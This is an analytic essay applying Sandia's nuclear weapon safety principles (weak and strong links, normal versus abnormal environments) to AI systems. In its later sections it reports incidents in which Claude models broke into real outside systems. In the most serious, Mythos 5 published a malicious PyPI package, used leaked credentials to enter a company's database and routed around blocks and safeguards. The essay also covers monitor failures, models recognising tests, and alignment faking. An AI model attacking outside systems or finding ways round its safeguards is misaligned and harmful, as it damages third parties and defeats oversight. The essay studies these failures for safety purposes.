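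If one strong link fails before the weak link, the other strong link may still block the current, but the weapon now depends on it alone. Suppose that link keeps its 1 in 1,000 rating. The weapon then meets the one-in-a-million limit only if a strong link fails before the weak link in no more than 1 fire in 1,000. Assuming the remaining link keeps its rating is generous, because the same fire is heating both strong links.

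A strong link that fails early does not necessarily cause a detonation. Helton and colleagues call the event a "loss of assured safety" because engineers can no longer rely on the design to prevent one. Their worked example is an imaginary system of several compartments in a fire. They repeat the calculation with 100 sets of assumed values for quantities that engineers do not know exactly, which gives a range of probability curves instead of a single answer.

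Sandia is still refining the method. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2022) extends it to links that first deteriorate and fail only after a delay. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/Strong Link Systems* (Brooks, Darby and Helton) uses evidence theory to study the time and temperature margins for one weak link and two strong links. Evidence theory can give a lower and an upper bound when the data do not justify a single probability.

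This work weakens the claim that a designer can avoid analysing particular accidents. Under the physical argument, the designer does not need to know how hot a fire might become, but still needs to know how heat travels through the weapon and what has already broken when the fire starts.

### How Sandia defends the claim

Sandia does not expect tests to close this gap. Donnell says it is "impossible to test-in safety", partly because tests destroy expensive hardware and no facilities exist for some conditions. Engineers instead simulate accidents with computer models and check the models with physical tests. According to Weaver, tests also give some insight into complex conditions that the models cannot represent accurately.

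The design argument also depends on the factory making each part correctly. A weak link made of the wrong material might melt too late, and inspectors cannot test every finished part by heating it. Sandia therefore puts special controls on the manufacture of safety-critical parts and tests samples from the stockpile over the years. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025), a federal oversight body, wrote to the Secretary of Energy in October about an allegation, received in 2024, of deficiencies in how contractors or officials make, certify and check the quality of weapon safety components. If such deficiencies exist, they could affect many weapons at once.

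Sandia's other defence is independent assessment. Designers must prove that a weapon is safe, and reviewers look for flaws in the proof. According to Brewer, the laboratory's nuclear safety assessors have their own funding and managers, report directly to Sandia's executives, and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety from design to dismantlement. Donnell acknowledges that some aspects of the designs never reach the perfection that "assured safety" implies, but says the reviews at least make the laboratory's leaders better informed about them.

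The practice continues in the yearly review of the stockpile, for which Sandia has three teams make independent assessments (Sandia Lab News, 2025). Three teams can catch errors that one would miss, but they may also all miss the same error. If all three relied on the same faulty model of a fire, they could all approve the same unsafe design. In a 2009 presentation, Brewer also said that people who check someone else's work often expect to find few errors and look less carefully.

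## Applying the distinction to AI systems

No known proposal sets separate requirements for AI developers in normal and abnormal environments, in those terms. Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but they rarely cover weapon design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. One of the works discusses "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Those locks guard against deliberate unauthorised use, so they count as use control rather than safety.

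*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts the Goldsboro accident and lists ENDS among the precedents for defending AI systems in layers. It argues against relying on a single safeguard and takes its detailed frameworks from cybersecurity. ENDS is narrower than layered defense, because Sandia gives no safety credit to devices outside the ENDS safety theme.

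Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has drawn lessons from the links themselves, which he thinks probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions. He also compares the conflict between usefulness and safety in AI with the always/never requirement, under which a weapon must always work but never go off by mistake. His comparison does not include the further step of giving up "always" in an accident.

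Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made the broadest appeal for using other fields' safety practices. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a specification hundreds of pages long, with the required behaviour and acceptable errors for each area of use. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He considers their methods the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time. But he argues that nobody knows how to apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

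### The two requirements restated for AI

Under a rough AI version of the nuclear distinction, a system would have to be both useful and safe in its intended use. Outside that use, it could stop, refuse or fail at the task, but it must not cause harm. For example, suppose a shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and a fault scrambles the customer records. The agent could leave every refund unpaid until someone repairs the records, but it must not send the money to strangers.

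Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Whether an environment is abnormal depends instead on what developers demand of the system there, so either can occur without the other. If a company sells a self-driving car for winter use after testing it only on dry roads, snow is a distribution shift but a normal environment, because the buyer needs the car to drive in it. Conversely, some developers train models on deliberately impossible tasks to teach the models to give up. Those tasks are abnormal environments because nobody expects a model to complete them, even though they are part of its training.

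### A test connected to the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each began as an exercise in which the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

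Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that most worried Anthropic. It had read that a user at the fictional company would periodically install a certain software package. The package did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model created an email account, registered with PyPI and published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

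Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly reached that judgment for only about 1 percent.

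Anthropic does not use the nuclear terms or make the following classification. The exercise as planned, cut off from the internet, was the normal environment. The open connection created an abnormal environment, because nobody had expected it and nobody needed the model to finish the exercise under those conditions. By Walske's reasoning, it was acceptable for the model to fail the exercise, but not to attack other people's computers. The fault was in the equipment around the system, as it was in 1962, when a loose nut armed four bombs.

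Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it ships with released models, as is standard for such tests. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how the models themselves behave than of how often a finished product would cause such harm.

The distinction between normal and abnormal environments suits nuclear weapons for five reasons, each of which is harder to defend for AI. Designers can describe the conditions in which a weapon must work, and a weapon that fails to work cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Engineers understand the physics that a weapon's safety depends on, and they try to keep its safeguards independent of one another. A fire also cannot plan ways around those safeguards.

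### Describing the intended use

Byrnes's main objection is that an AI system that founds and runs a company, and invents new lines of business, would keep encountering conditions its developers had not listed in its specification. A sensor's designers can specify what it must measure, how often, with how much error and at what temperatures. But when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet.

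One reply is to specify only what the system must not do. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could occur. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, its designers treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent. Byrnes had anticipated a similar reply. He argues that a system that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. A single rule against doing bad things would be enough for a system that obeys the spirit of its rules, he says, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a system would obey that rule either.

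Another commenter would settle for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99 percent of the time. The commenter argues that vehicle engineers make useful progress without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes answers that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The same car might fail completely at high speed in cold rain, even with no other cars on the road, so he attributes the problem to distribution shift rather than the complexity of traffic. He also expects developers to move beyond narrow tasks, because a system that could run companies unaided would be worth so much money.

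The nuclear approach suggests a compromise that neither of them discusses. Developers could declare the dry track the normal environment, where the car must drive well, and require only that it hurt nobody in the rain. But something would have to recognise the rain and stop the car. A thermal weak link works without anyone or anything recognising the fire, because the heat itself melts it.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's own judgement was a poor safeguard. It reasoned that PyPI's defences against automated registration smelled "like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later replayed the moment just before the model committed to the malicious package, adding signs that the target was real. With those signs, the share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent,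 but it went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent either way. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

### A safe way to stop

The second half of the requirement assumes that a system can stop without causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a train that stops when it fails. They call this a safe failure and contrast it with an unsafe one, such as a crash. A chatbot can often fail safely by declining to answer.

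Once a nuclear weapon's weak link fails, nothing else has to work to keep the weapon safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without them. Designers can provide a fallback, such as handing control to a pilot or restoring the old records, but the fallback then has to work in the abnormal environment. This brings back part of the reliability requirement that separating normal from abnormal environments was supposed to remove.

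Even where stopping would be harmless, the system needs a way to stop. In the January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The effect of an instruction may also fade. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of cases. When three turns of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the harmful step, it stopped in 40 percent. An instruction to a model therefore does not meet Sandia's requirement that a weak link fail irreversibly.

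Developers can train models to stop more readily. Anthropic gives models training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards them only if they accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and one without. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version.

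The company now considers this a mistake. It later took a copy of the model from the middle of the original training run and trained it on a broader set of exercises that teach such boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The Army's objection in the 1950s to an extra warhead switch reflected the same conflict.

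### Understanding and testing

Sandia relies on physical principles because no feasible number of tests could confirm Walske's limits. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same argument about computer systems. They calculate that confirming a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing.

Aircraft manufacturers get around this problem by examining the design closely. If they are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, a successful test of *n* hours supports a prediction of about 10*n* hours without failure. For a new fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may therefore be enough, and each year of safe service supports a prediction of safety for the next. Byrnes gives a more extreme example of what engineers can achieve through understanding. His former colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe that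 worked on its first visit to the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not have tested it beforehand.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think engineers can gain this kind of confidence in machine learning. Training produces a system's behaviour from examples, and nobody understands the result in enough detail to rule out faults. Inferring from one year to the next also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a software update or a change of surroundings can make that assumption false.

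They still think people can use AI in critical systems if simpler components that engineers do understand monitor it and can overrule it. The safety argument then no longer depends on understanding the AI. But a component that monitors a self-driving car must detect other vehicles, which usually requires AI, whereas a strong link only has to detect its signal.

Measured failure rates for AI models are far higher than the weapon limits. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8 percent. That is about 14 failures in 100, whereas Walske allowed one in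 a million per accident.

The comparison shows only the difference in scale, because the exam measures correct answers, not safety. A model can miscount mugs without harming anyone, and it might cause harm by correctly answering a question about explosives. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. But even a perfect score on 544 questions could not support a claim much stronger than 1 failure in 180, by the same arithmetic used for weapon switches.

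Anthropic's attempt to recreate the incidents in simulation comes closer to a test of safety in an abnormal environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger, since the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

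### Safeguards with shared weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the problem of common-cause failure to the methods developers use to make AI systems behave safely. In its example, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same circumstances.

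To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. They judge that three of the cheapest methods have nearly the same weaknesses, and that five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. In the first method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. In the second, an AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. One of the five shared conditions is a model that pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Another is a task whose results are about as hard to check as to produce.

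Six of the seven methods could also fail if a model generalized dangerously from its training to new situations. This matters especially for abnormal environments, because a distribution shift could defeat several safeguards at once, just as a fire can damage several switches.

Dung and Mai suggest combining methods that fail for different reasons. They favour pairing debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with a technique that alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. On their analysis, the pair would cover almost every condition, but not dangerous generalisation. They call the work exploratory. Like Sandia's claims of independence, it rests on judgement rather than failure data. It also leaves out monitoring and other protections outside the model.

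Copies of one AI model share their training, so they may misbehave in the same way. This could undermine the redundancy that one commenter on Byrnes's essay hopes for, in which a data centre full of AI systems has enough sound ones to make up for the few that misbehave. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's.

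A separate monitor can also share a weakness with the model it watches. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews a model's actions afterwards, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it could not. The claim that everything was simulated had misled both the model and the monitor.

### A hazard that looks for another route

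Sandia puts deliberate attack in a separate category called malevolent environments. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that ordinary safety engineering is a poor guide when the AI system may be working against its safeguards.

A defender of the analogy could reply that most failures of AI systems are still accidents. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. On that evidence, the models were not adversaries in the way a saboteur is.

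Mythos 5 also differed from a fire in that it looked for another route when one was blocked. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, but the providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, and when that failed it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. In later tests with a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, it often tried similar actions by another route, though Anthropic saw only simple variations and thinks the safeguard would have largely succeeded.

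This persistence weakens the principle of incompatibility, which relies on accidents not producing the signal that opens a barrier. A model pursuing a task can search for the password or credential it needs, and Mythos 5 first reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise. Anthropic adds that models may come to recognise tests and behave better during them, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.
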